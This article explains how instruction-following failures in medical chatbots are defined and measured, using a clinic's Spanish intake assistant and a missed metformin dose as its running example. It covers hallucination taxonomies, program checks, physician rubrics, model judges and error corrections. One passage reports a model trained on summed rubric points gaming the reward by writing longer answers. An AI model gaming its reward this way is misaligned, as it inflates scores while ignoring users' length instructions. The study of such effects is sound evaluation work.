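# Instruction-following failures in medical chatbots

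## What counts as a failure to follow instructions?

Medical chatbots answer patients' health questions and help clinicians with notes, letters and referrals. The people who run and use them may instruct them to reply in Spanish, stay under 75 words or avoid giving a diagnosis. Nonadherence means that a chatbot's answer fails to satisfy an instruction the chatbot received. It does not depend on whether the answer is medically accurate.

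A chatbot consists of a language model and the software that passes messages between the model and the user. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good responses, so that it carries out a request instead of continuing the text.

Both the organisation that deploys a chatbot and the user give the model instructions. The organisation writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages and that the user normally never sees. The software joins the system prompt and the messages into one text, and the model continues it. An instruction makes a certain kind of answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Unless somebody adds a separate checker, nothing checks that an answer stays within a word limit or is in Spanish when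 the instructions require it.

System prompts vary considerably in how much they require. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) includes the system prompts used to test language models on health tasks. One only describes a helpful medical assistant that gives accurate and informative responses. Another requires a single letter from A to D, with no explanation or other text.

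A *constraint* is a single requirement on an answer. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting faulty model output, distinguishes the constraints in an instruction (subject, format, length) from the type of task it sets, such as summarising or translating. A model can get either of these right while failing at the other.

### A clinic's intake assistant

A clinic might use a chatbot to collect details before a nurse calls the patient back. The system prompt makes the chatbot an intake assistant that may repeat general advice from a medicine's leaflet but must not diagnose. It must answer in Spanish, in three bullets and at most 75 words. The clinic also supplies a template to help the nurse find things quickly. The template has one bullet each for the medicine, the missed dose and the next step, each with a placeholder to fill in. Patients can phone the nurse for free.

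A patient writes, in Spanish, that she forgot last night's tablet of metformin, a diabetes medicine, and feels tired today. Should she take two now? She adds that she cannot pay for an appointment before Friday. This reply keeps all the instructions, in 33 words:

- *Medicina:* metformina.
- *Dosis olvidada:* la de anoche. No tome dos pastillas para compensarla.
- *Qué hacer:* tome la próxima a su hora habitual. Si sigue cansada, llame a la enfermera; la llamada es gratuita.

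In English, this means that the medicine is metformin and the missed dose is last night's. She should not take two tablets to make up for it. She should take the next one at the usual time and, if she is still tired, phone the nurse for free.

Each reply in the table goes wrong in one way. All but the first are translated from Spanish.

| Way of failing | Reply | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, format or length (6A) | *Medicine:* metformin. *Missed dose:* last night's; don't take two tablets. *Next step:* take the next one at the usual hour. | The reply is in English. |
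| Broken template (6B) | *Medicine:* {name}. *Missed dose:* {time}. *Next step:* take one tablet at the usual hour, not two. | Two placeholders are still empty. |
| Ignored user constraint (6C) | *Medicine:* metformin. *Missed dose:* last night's; don't take two tablets. *Next step:* book a private appointment today. | She cannot pay before Friday. |
| Misread or disregarded scope (6D) | *Medicine:* metformin, which makes the liver release less sugar. *Missed dose:* last night's; don't take two tablets. *Next step:* take the next one on time, walk daily, eat more fibre and ask about newer diabetes drugs. | A question about one tablet got a lesson on diabetes. |
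| Role violation | *Medicine:* metformin. *Missed dose:* last night's; don't take two tablets. *Next step:* take the next one on time. You are tired because your diabetes is out of control. | The last sentence is a diagnosis. |
| Answer to the wrong question | *Medicine:* metformin. *Missed dose:* last night's. *Next step:* take metformin with food to avoid an upset stomach. | She asked whether to take two. |

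### The four codes, and what they miss

The labels 6A to 6D come from Pan and colleagues, who sort the faults of medical answers into seven groups. Group six is failure to follow explicit or implicit instructions. Their definitions are working rules for a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers).

Code 6A applies when the user has clearly demanded a language, format or length and the answer misses it by a wide margin. For example, it applies when a user asks for Spanish bullet points of no more than 150 words and gets 400 words of English paragraphs. An answer that runs ten words over a limit would normally pass. So would a paragraph in response to "list the meds", because the user never mentioned bullets. By this standard, an 85-word reply to the clinic's patient is fine, although the clinic set its limit at 75.

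Code 6B applies when a model ignores the placeholders in a template or invents new ones. The example for 6C is recommending an expensive MRI scan after the user has mentioned financial limits. The example for 6D is giving a full essay on how the disease works to a user who wants a short list of possible diagnoses.

These codes overlap. Pan and colleagues also list under 6C an English reply to a patient who speaks only Spanish, so the first reply in the table could fit 6A, 6C or both. The essay under 6D is presumably also too long. The overlap doesn't affect a count of answers with any instruction failure, but it makes the different kinds harder to compare. The line between instruction failures and other failures is also unclear. Overlooking a stated budget is coded 6C, while overlooking a stated penicillin allergy falls into a different group, for neglected context, although the patient has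 ruled something out in both cases.

Ordinary safety disclaimers never count as failures, and neither do departures from an instruction where "absolute obedience would be unsafe or impossible".

Role violations have no code because the judge is given only the user's message and the reply, not the system prompt. It would not have the clinic's ban on diagnosis, its three bullets or its word limit, and would have to infer the need for Spanish from the language of the patient's message. The codes describe what users ask for, which may be the smaller part of a deployed chatbot's instructions.

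Pan and colleagues did test one standing instruction, as part of their privacy audit. They gave models requests that would breach patient confidentiality, and the models leaked information in 86% of cases on average. When a system prompt told them to adhere strictly to privacy law, they still leaked information in 67%. Each of these later leaks broke a standing instruction, but it counts as a privacy failure, not a code 6. However, the user was asking for what the system prompt prohibited, so the models could not follow both instructions.

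Answers to the wrong question fit the codes badly for another reason. The wording of 6D includes "misinterpretation", which could be stretched to cover them, but its example is an answer that covers too much. The metformin-with-food reply is short, on topic and true, but it misses the *clinical intent*, which is what the patient or clinician needs to find out or get done. The literal wording of a request may express that intent poorly. Xu and colleagues come closer with a category for output that performs a different type of task from the one requested. Even that category does not quite fit a reply that gives advice about the right medicine but leaves out the advice the user wanted.

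### Factual error, refusal and medical guidelines

Suppose the clinic's chatbot sends three correctly labelled bullets in Spanish, 30 words long, that tell the patient to take two tablets, and this contradicts the leaflet. The reply would pass a check on language, bullets and length even though the advice is wrong. It is also worse for the patient than anything in the table, except perhaps the false reassurance of a confident diagnosis.

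A refusal can follow the instructions or break them. A chatbot that declines to explain the patient's tiredness follows the clinic's instructions, but one that declines to say anything about the missed tablet doesn't, because the clinic had allowed leaflet advice. So a refusal needs checking against the instructions like any other answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, where they classify declining to answer as expressed uncertainty rather than confident error. The difference matters to patients because those who read "I don't know" at least know to ask someone else.

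"Guideline adherence" means agreement with medical guidelines, the published recommendations on how to treat a condition, rather than following instructions. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and cites a US guideline that excludes patients above 190. The drug may well be appropriate, but the cited guideline does not support it. This error does not involve any instruction to the chatbot. Pan and colleagues likewise classify outdated guidelines with false medical facts, not under code 6.

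### Is a broken instruction a hallucination?

Pan and colleagues call all seven of their groups hallucinations, including code 6. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, which describes a system for reviewing medical answers, likewise lists "task misunderstanding" first among its eight kinds of medical hallucination. Its definition covers misreading the medical question, the task requirements or the constraints. This will seem odd to anyone who understands hallucination as making things up, because the clinic's English reply contains nothing made up.

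*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, it came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. Kim and colleagues describe a broader use that also covers output that conflicts with instructions, context or logic.

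*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) classifies "instruction inconsistency" as a type of faithfulness hallucination, in which the output departs from what the user supplied. In its example, the user asks for a question to be translated and the model answers it instead. Xu and colleagues and the LingSante team both build on this survey. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example very like the clinic's, in which the user asks for a Spanish translation and the model responds in English. *HalluScan* (2026) makes "instruction hallucination" a third main category, alongside factual and faithfulness hallucination.

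If hallucination originally meant unfaithfulness to the input, then failing to follow an instruction arguably counts as hallucination, because the instruction is part of the input. But the term has never had a settled definition. When Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

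Narrower definitions of hallucination cover only false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which are one kind of error. In medicine, *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines them as responses that appear convincing but are factually incorrect, and it lists 13 types, revised with help from a clinical panel. None of these types is a failure to follow instructions, but some aren't false statements either, such as leaving out a critical step or failing to ask for more information.

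Liu and colleagues state the narrow view most exactly. Split an answer $y$ into the set of claims it makes, $C(y)$. Choose a reference world $W$, meaning whatever counts as the truth for the task, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. A function $T$ then marks each claim $c$, given the input $x$, as true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if and only if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

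None of the six replies in the table clearly meets this test. Most contain only true statements and advice. The diagnosis comes closest, but nobody can tell from one message whether the patient's diabetes is out of control, and Liu and colleagues would not automatically count a claim as a hallucination when its truth is unknown. A reply that began "here is your answer in under 75 words" but contained 120 would count, because it makes a false claim about its own length.

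Classifying instruction failures as hallucinations is useful when a chatbot misreads the question, because reviewers then have to check whether the answer addresses it. A reviewer who checks only facts will approve the metformin-with-food reply, since it contains no false sentence, and the patient may go on to take two tablets. The case for including word limits and bullet points is much weaker. Xu and colleagues also classify missed format and length requirements as hallucinations, even though they attribute them to a failure to follow instructions rather than to contradictions in content.

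A hallucination rate that also counts instruction-following failures is hard to interpret. A model that writes paragraphs instead of bullets can have the same rate as one that invents doses. Better medical references might reduce the invented doses but would not fix the formatting. The two kinds of error can also move in opposite directions, as in the audit by Pan and colleagues, where models that reason step by step hallucinated more often overall but broke instructions less often.

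Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found the same tension in training. When they trained LLaMA-7B, a general model, to follow instructions, it became less faithful to the text it was given. Vicuna-7B, already trained on instructions, followed them less well after further training on tasks that depend on a supplied text. Both models are small and old by now, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Still, if a scheme counts both properties as "faithfulness", a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

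The wide definition also separates instructions that belong together. The LingSante report classifies diagnosing beyond an authorised role as a compliance risk, separate from its hallucination categories. If the clinic's chatbot misread the word limit, that would therefore count as a hallucination, while ignoring the ban on diagnosis would count as a compliance risk, even though both rules are in the same system prompt.

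*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of 10,000 medical questions with correct and hallucinated answers, shows how failures to answer a question can be confused with factual errors. The paper defines hallucination as plausible but factually incorrect output, yet it labels 76% of the dataset "misinterpretation of question". Its example of this category asks whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis. The answer correctly explains that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, but doesn't say whether it improves survival.

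Pandit and colleagues had a language model write bad answers on purpose and choose which kind of error to make, so the 76% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots misread questions. They also asked for incorrect answers that were close in meaning to the correct one, so many of the answers labeled as misreadings may simply be false. Farrow and colleagues later compared 490 pairs of answers from the dataset. With a general set of scoring criteria, they distinguished good answers from bad mostly through checks on facts and medical guidelines, while checks on relevance contributed little. We would expect the relevance checks to contribute more if most of the bad answers were irrelevant.

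## How is nonadherence scored?

To measure how often the clinic's intake assistant breaks an instruction, a nurse could read a thousand replies and count the failures, but would have to start again whenever somebody edited the system prompt. Most published figures therefore come from methods that take less work. A program can check any constraint that only requires counting or matching text. Physicians can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one test case, each worth some points. A model judge can read the reply and decide whether it follows the instruction. These methods overlap in practice, because a model judge usually applies the physicians' rubric.

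### Checks by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test of this kind. It has 541 prompts containing instructions that a short program can verify. Several of its 25 types of instruction would suit a clinic, such as keeping to a word limit, using an exact number of bullets, writing in one language throughout, and avoiding forbidden words. Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because readers would disagree about whether an answer had followed them. A newer and harder test, IFBench, has 58 types of instruction, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

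For the clinic, a program could run five checks on each reply:

1. Run a language detector. Pass if the reply is in Spanish.
2. Count the lines that start with a bullet mark. Pass if there are three.
3. Split the text at the spaces and count the words. Pass if there are 75 or fewer.
4. Look for the labels *Medicina*, *Dosis olvidada* and *Qué hacer*, in that order. Pass if all three are there.
5. Search for text in curly brackets. Pass if there is none, since a bracket means an unfilled placeholder.

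The correct 33-word reply passes all five checks. Of the six faulty replies in the earlier table, the English one fails checks 1 and 4, and the one with empty placeholders fails check 5. The other four pass every check, including the diagnosis and the advice to take metformin with food. A well-formatted reply telling the patient to take two tablets also passes. The clinic could add a list of forbidden words to catch diagnoses, but a chatbot can diagnose without using the word "diagnosis", and the list would also flag a reply in which the chatbot says it cannot give one.

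Program checks also make mistakes on the constraints they do cover. In the correct reply, the labels are in italics, which the raw text marks with asterisks. A program that checks whether a bullet begins with "Medicina" will find an asterisk there and fail the reply. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem, so they report a loose score next to the strict one. The loose check also tries versions of the answer without asterisks, without the first line or without the last line, and passes the answer if any version passes. This keeps a harmless "Sure, here it is" at the top from causing a failure, but it can also pass an answer that breaks a constraint. For example, an 85-word reply to the clinic's patient would pass the 75-word limit if its last line had ten words or more.

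*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a paper on prompts with up to 20 instructions, reports an audit of its scoring programs. People labelled answers by hand without seeing the program's verdict. After the researchers fixed one program that had counted the opening line of a code block as a short title, 18 of the 19 audited programs matched the hand labels every time. The remaining one checked whether an answer named at least two sources, and it wrongly failed three answers out of 15. Full agreement on such a small sample is limited evidence of accuracy, because a program that errs on one answer in ten still has about a one in five chance of getting 15 in a row right.

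For constraints that depend on meaning, simple pattern matching does worse than a model judge, though perhaps by less than one would guess. In the privacy audit by Pan and colleagues, a program using text patterns and a list of medical terms agreed with physicians on 162 of 200 cases, while a model judge agreed with them on 186.

### The share of constraints and the share of answers

Once each check has returned a pass or a fail, there are two ways to add up the results. Take $N$ answers, where answer $i$ has $m_i$ constraints, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The share of constraints met is

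$$C = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i},$$

and the share of answers that meet all their constraints is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} s_{ij}.$$

The product is 1 only if every $s_{ij}$ is 1, so a single failure makes the whole answer fail. When the answers are uncorrected first attempts, $A$ is the *first-pass compliance*.

The clinic's six faulty replies get 30 checks in total and pass 27, so $C$ is 90%. Four of the six pass all their checks, so $A$ is 67%. The English reply accounts for two of the three failed checks, although it contains only one mistake.

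The gap between the two figures grows with the number of constraints. If a chatbot meets each of five constraints 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all five in $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of its answers. With ten constraints, this falls to 60%. Real failures are not independent, as the English reply shows. The chatbot would meet all five constraints in 95% of its answers if all the failures fell on the same answers, and in 75% if no two did. Independence is thus close to the worst case, and a clinic that knows only $C$ can't calculate $A$.

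When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it followed 83.6% of the instructions but satisfied only 76.9% of the prompts in full, even though each prompt contained only one to three instructions. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%. These models are long out of date, but the two ways of counting still give different results, and a developer can truthfully quote the higher one.

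$A$ is the better figure for the clinic if the nurse's software rejects any reply with a missing label. But it weights all failures equally, so a reply of 76 words counts the same as one in a language the patient can't read.

There is weak evidence that IFEval scores predict performance in medicine. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 7,747 multiple-choice questions about the next step in published decision trees for cancer care. The models' ranking on these questions correlated at 0.71 with their ranking on IFEval and at 0.85 with their ranking on a test of medical knowledge. The evidence is weak because larger and newer models tend to do better on most tests, which would produce a correlation even if following a word limit and following a decision tree were otherwise unrelated.

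### Physician-written rubrics

A rubric can cover things a program can't check, such as whether the patient got an answer to her question. The main example in medicine is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations published by OpenAI. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

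Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something a good answer should contain, and negative points penalise something harmful or wrong. If $p_k$ is the value of criterion $k$, and $M$ is the set of criteria that the answer meets, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} p_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0} p_k}.$$

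The denominator includes only the positive points, so an answer scores 1 if it earns all of them and meets no negative criterion. A harmful answer can score below 0. OpenAI clips only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1, whereas Ravichandran and colleagues describe clipping each answer's score.

A physician might write the following rubric for the clinic's patient. The points are invented for illustration.

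| Criterion | Points | Correct reply | English reply | Reply with diagnosis | "Take two tablets" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to take two tablets | +10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tells her to take the next one at the usual time | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Is in Spanish | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Has three bullets and at most 75 words | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States a diagnosis | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
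| Tells her to take two tablets | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Score** | | 20/20 = 1 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 14/20 = 0.70 | −5/20 = −0.25 |

Unlike the program, the rubric ranks the dangerous reply last. But it gives the English reply 0.85, which looks like a good mark, even though the patient may be unable to read it. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points earned elsewhere make up for a missed criterion. A total score is therefore a poor measure of nonadherence.

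HealthBench partly solves this by tagging each criterion with one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Instruction following means complying with specific user instructions, such as a requested format, "without compromising medical safety". Suppose the physician gives this tag to the Spanish, format and diagnosis criteria in the table. Scored on those alone, the English reply gets 2 points out of 5, or 0.4, and the reply with a diagnosis gets −1 out of 5, or −0.2. But the definition refers to the user's instructions, so a physician who saw only the patient's message would have no reason to write a criterion about the clinic's ban on diagnosis.

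Ravichandran and colleagues report scores by category for their own company's medical assistant, DR. INFO. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, it scored 0.71 for instruction following and 0.68 overall. The 0.71 is a score in points, not the share of answers that followed their instructions. Calculating that share would require the marks for each answer.

The worked examples for DR. INFO also show how much a score depends on the wording of a criterion. In one, a clinician asks for an outpatient progress note. DR. INFO writes a paragraph of lifestyle advice followed by four bullets, and gets full marks for "Follows format and task requirements", though a stricter reader might have wanted something that looked more like a note. In another, the user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. DR. INFO declines to name a cause and gets all the points,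 because the rubric rewards caution. That score is probably right, but because the answer breaks the user's instruction, it shows that total scores can rise while compliance falls.

A language model normally decides whether each criterion is met. OpenAI used GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a set of openly documented medical models, used Google's Gemma-4-31B and regraded a model that OpenAI had already scored. Gemma's score was 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on across many conversations, but it graded more leniently on criteria written for a single conversation. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under the same grader and does not compare its results with published ones. Language models can agree closely with physicians when the criteria are clear. Pan and colleagues first discarded subjective criteria such as conciseness, which users do ask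 for, and GPT-4.1 then matched their physicians on 189 of 197 items.

### Why long answers gain points

Rubrics of this kind favour long answers. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on another medical model, found that its base model lost HealthBench points mostly by omitting required items, and much less by triggering penalties. An answer that covers more will include more of those items, and the extra text lowers the score only if it meets a negative criterion.

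This can reward a chatbot for breaking a length limit. If the rubric above also gave 2 points each for mentioning the free phone line, listing symptoms that need urgent help, and suggesting a way to remember tablets, the maximum would be 26. A 70-word reply that met the original criteria and had room for one of these extras would get 22 points, or 0.85. A 150-word reply with all three extras would lose 2 points for its length but still get 24, or 0.92.

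OpenAI's follow-up, HealthBench Professional (April 2026), tests answers to clinicians and adjusts the scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), which used the benchmark to compare models, explains that each score is adjusted before averaging, and that only the final average is clipped to the reporting range. A single very long answer can therefore score below zero and lower the average.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows the size of the effect. A team at the company NAVER trained a medical model with rubric scores as its reward. In one version, a judge marked each criterion separately and software added up the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. The model trained on the added-up points wrote answers about twice as long, which met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, against 72.9% for the other version. On HealthBench Professional,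 the longer answers scored 68.3 against 64.1 before the length adjustment and 44.6 against 53.5 after it. On the hardest part of the original HealthBench, the adjustment lowered their score from 56.2 to 3.8.

A HealthBench score means little unless readers know whether it was adjusted for length. The adjustment is based on the answer's length and doesn't consider the user's instructions, so a detailed two-page letter is marked down even when a clinician requested one.

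Length aside, HealthBench Professional scores also look low because OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians' own answers scored 43.7. A score in the forties therefore doesn't mean that most of the advice was bad.

### Seven judges and an orchestrator

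A model judge can also work without a rubric for each case. It gets general definitions of the faults to look for, together with the user's message and the reply. The detector that Pan and colleagues built works this way. It has seven specialist judges, one for each of their groups of faults: medical facts, citations, reasoning, context, safety, instructions, and anything else. Each judge is OpenAI's o3 model with its own system prompt and ten worked examples. Another model, GPT-4o, acts as the orchestrator, which chooses the judges to run and combines their verdicts. The detector processes a reply as follows:

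1. The orchestrator writes its own ideal reply to the user and compares the chatbot's reply with it.
2. It always calls the fact and safety judges. It calls the citation, reasoning, context and instruction judges if the comparison suggests a problem, and its prompt tells it to call a judge when in doubt.
3. Each judge returns 0 for no fault, 0.5 for uncertain, or one or more codes such as 6A, with a short reason.
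4. If all of these judges return 0, the orchestrator calls the seventh judge as a final sweep.
5. The orchestrator merges the codes and drops the letters, so 6A and 6D both become 6.

The instruction judge follows a similar routine. Its prompt tells it to write an ideal reply that obeys every instruction, list the user's explicit instructions, check the chatbot's reply against each one, and report only the codes it is certain of.

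The fact and safety judges should find nothing wrong with the clinic's English reply. The result then depends on whether the orchestrator calls the instruction judge because a Spanish question got an English answer. If it does, that judge should return 6A or 6C. If it doesn't, the seventh judge runs, but its prompt is about demographic bias and invented details, so the reply will probably pass. For the reply with a diagnosis, the reasoning judge may flag an unsupported claim. The instruction judge has no grounds to flag the reply because it is never given the clinic's ban.

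Pan and colleagues validated the detector on 260 cases. Of these, 131 came from prompts that had led older models to give faulty answers, and the other 129 were near-ideal answers from HealthBench that a physician had rechecked. The detector classified 81.9% of the cases correctly. It caught 83.2% of the faulty ones (its recall, or sensitivity), and 79.8% of the cases it flagged were faulty (its precision). They then ran 15 models on the 131 prompts. The seven models that reason step by step before answering had instruction failures in 7.6% of their answers, compared with 10.5% for the other eight.

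### Can the two figures be trusted?

On 131 prompts, 7.6% is about 10 answers per model and 10.5% is about 14, so the difference between reasoning models and others is about four answers per model. The two groups also differ in size, age and developer, so reasoning may not be the cause. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced most of them.

The prompts come from a collection that a team at Stanford built by trying to make chatbots fail, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed on all of them. That makes the overall fault rates much higher than they would be on the prompts patients and clinicians usually write. The effect on instruction failures is harder to predict, because the older models could have failed for any reason. A prompt that produced a false drug interaction may contain no word limit, template or budget for a chatbot to ignore. Such prompts still count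 in the denominator, so the failure rate among prompts that do set constraints could be much higher than 10%.

Several features of the detector lower the count. The orchestrator doesn't always call the instruction judge, and the judge doesn't count slight overruns and omits uncertain codes. A program checking the clinic's constraints would report more failures on the same replies, but neither count would be wrong because they are based on different standards.

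The 81.9% doesn't help much either, because it measures how often the detector correctly classifies an answer as faulty or not, whatever the fault. Pan and colleagues' account of the validation gives no separate accuracy for instruction failures. The detector could miss most of these and still reach 81.9% by catching false medical claims.

The figure may be too high even for the whole detector. The faulty answers came from older chatbots and the clean ones from a curated set, so they were presumably easier to tell apart than good and bad answers from the same model. The paper also calls the ten worked examples in each judge's prompt "positive samples", its term for the 131 faulty cases. If the examples came from that set, the prompts contained part of the test. Agreement with the physicians' labels also depended on the model used. Measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement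 and 0 means no more than chance, it was 0.64 for the detector but only 0.37 for a version built on Anthropic's Claude models. For comparison, *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for a judge that only classified answers as safe or unsafe for patients.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge's errors add noise to the measured nonadherence rate and also shift it in a predictable direction. Epidemiologists have long had a correction for this shift. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes the correction's original use, estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

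The correction requires the judge's sensitivity ($q_1$), the share of faulty answers it flags, and its specificity ($q_0$), the share of clean answers it does not flag. The detector by Pan and colleagues has a sensitivity of 0.83. Their other figures imply a specificity of about 0.80, so the detector wrongly flags about one clean answer in five.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty. The detector flags 83 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 clean answers. The observed rate is then 26.3%, more than two and a half times the true 10%. In general, if $\theta$ is the true rate, the observed rate is

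$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving this for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With $p = 0.263$ this gives $0.063/0.63 = 0.10$, as it should. If none of the 1,000 answers is faulty, the detector still flags 200 of them, so an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of zero. Below 20%, the formula gives a negative number, which researchers usually set to zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). The model judge in that paper had a specificity of 0.968, so only observed rates below 3.2% are set to zero.

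An observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of zero, but also with a higher one. The specificity estimate of 0.80 comes from only 129 clean answers, and sampling error alone could put the real specificity between about 0.73 and 0.87. At 0.87, an observed 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 10%.

Pan and colleagues apply this correction to their hallucination rates, which seems to explain a discrepancy in their results. Their headline hallucination rate is 74% of test cases, but the rates they give for groups of models average only about 67%. Putting 67% into the formula gives 74%, so the group rates are probably uncorrected, as are the 7.6% and 10.5% that appear next to them.

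Correcting those two figures with the whole detector's sensitivity and specificity would reduce both to zero, because both are below 20%. The formula instead requires the sensitivity and specificity of the instruction judge within the detector. On clean answers, that judge's specificity must be at least as high as the whole detector's, since any false alarm by one judge is a false alarm by the detector. Its sensitivity could easily be lower, because the orchestrator sometimes doesn't call that judge. The table shows what the published figures would become under different assumptions.

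| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | 7.6% becomes | 10.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.83 | 0.95 | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 13.5% | 19.4% |

The last row may be closer to the truth than the first, because the instruction judge's prompt discourages it from flagging anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model judge with this weakness that checked the conversations of an automated transaction agent. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No correction can recover the failure rate from zero flags, because a judge that can't detect failures would flag nothing whether they were rare or common.

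Comparing two groups of models is riskier still. Each row of the table assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. It measures a judge's accuracy by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch, and in one subject, applying the same correction to both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. Pan and colleagues validated their detector on faulty answers from older models and then used it on 15 others. If the instruction judge raised false alarms about three percentage points more often for models that don't reason step by step, that alone would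 account for the gap between 7.6% and 10.5%.

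## How often do models break format instructions?

Programs can check whether a model followed most format instructions, so the reported failure rates rarely depend on a model judge. In a 2026 test, the best model broke the required format in 0.2% of its answers and the worst in 73%. The test's commercial models broke it in 3% to 14%.

### MedIF-Bench

*ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, presents a test called MedIF-Bench and a medical model also called ClinFusion. Each of the test's 900 samples combines a medical task with an instruction on how to lay out the answer. A program scores the answer 1 if it fully matches a text pattern and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of medical accuracy.

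There are seven types of task: multiple-choice questions, multiple-choice questions with added context, open questions, prognosis, report generation, treatment recommendations, and cases from SEER, a US cancer registry. Three samples show the range of formats:

- An answer to an open question must have the answer on the first line, a confidence level (high, medium or low) on the second and a short justification on the third.
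- A radiology report must describe the image under one heading and then give the findings and the overall impression under two more.
- A treatment plan must be in JSON, a text format that other software can read, with the model's reasoning in one field and a set of scores for each possible treatment in another.

The table gives the percentage of answers in the right format, overall and for three of the seven types.

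| Model | Overall | Multiple choice | Report generation | SEER cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 96.6 | 98 | 97 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 86.5 | 73.5 | 80 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Alibaba, general) | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (Alibaba, general) | 79.3 | 77 | 89 | 20 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 80.4 | 80.5 | 35 | 88 |
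| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 82.6 | 82.5 | 31 | 100 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (Google, medical) | 27.4 | 50.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ClinFusion-32B (Alibaba, medical) | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ClinFusion-32B scores higher on MedIF-Bench than any other medical model and all three commercial models. However, its developers also wrote the benchmark, and they had trained the model on similar tasks, using 21,000 instruction templates that required formats such as strict headings, JSON and tables. Two of Alibaba's general models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (99.8) and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B (99.7), scored slightly higher without the extra medical training.

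The small gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash isn't meaningful, because it depends on how the overall score is weighted. The overall score weights tasks with images and text-only tasks equally for the commercial models, but seems to give image tasks only about 45% of the weight for the other models. With that second weighting, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash would both score about 96.4. All three commercial models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

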